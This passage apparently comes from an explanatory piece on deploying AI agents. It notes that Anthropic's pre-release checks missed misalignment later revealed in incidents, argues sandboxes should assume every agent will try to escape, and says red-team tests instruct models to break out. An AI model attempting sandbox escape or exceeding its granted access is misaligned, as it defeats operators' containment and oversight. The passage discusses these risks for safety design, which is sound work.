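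An operator still can't simply choose whichever is cheaper. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as later incidents revealed, so its estimate of a could have been much too low. It is safer to design a sandbox as if every agent will try to escape, and red-team tests simulate this by telling a model to break out. After release, an agent usually needs access to the internet and its user's files to be useful, so its operators have to rely much more on its alignment and the product's safeguards.
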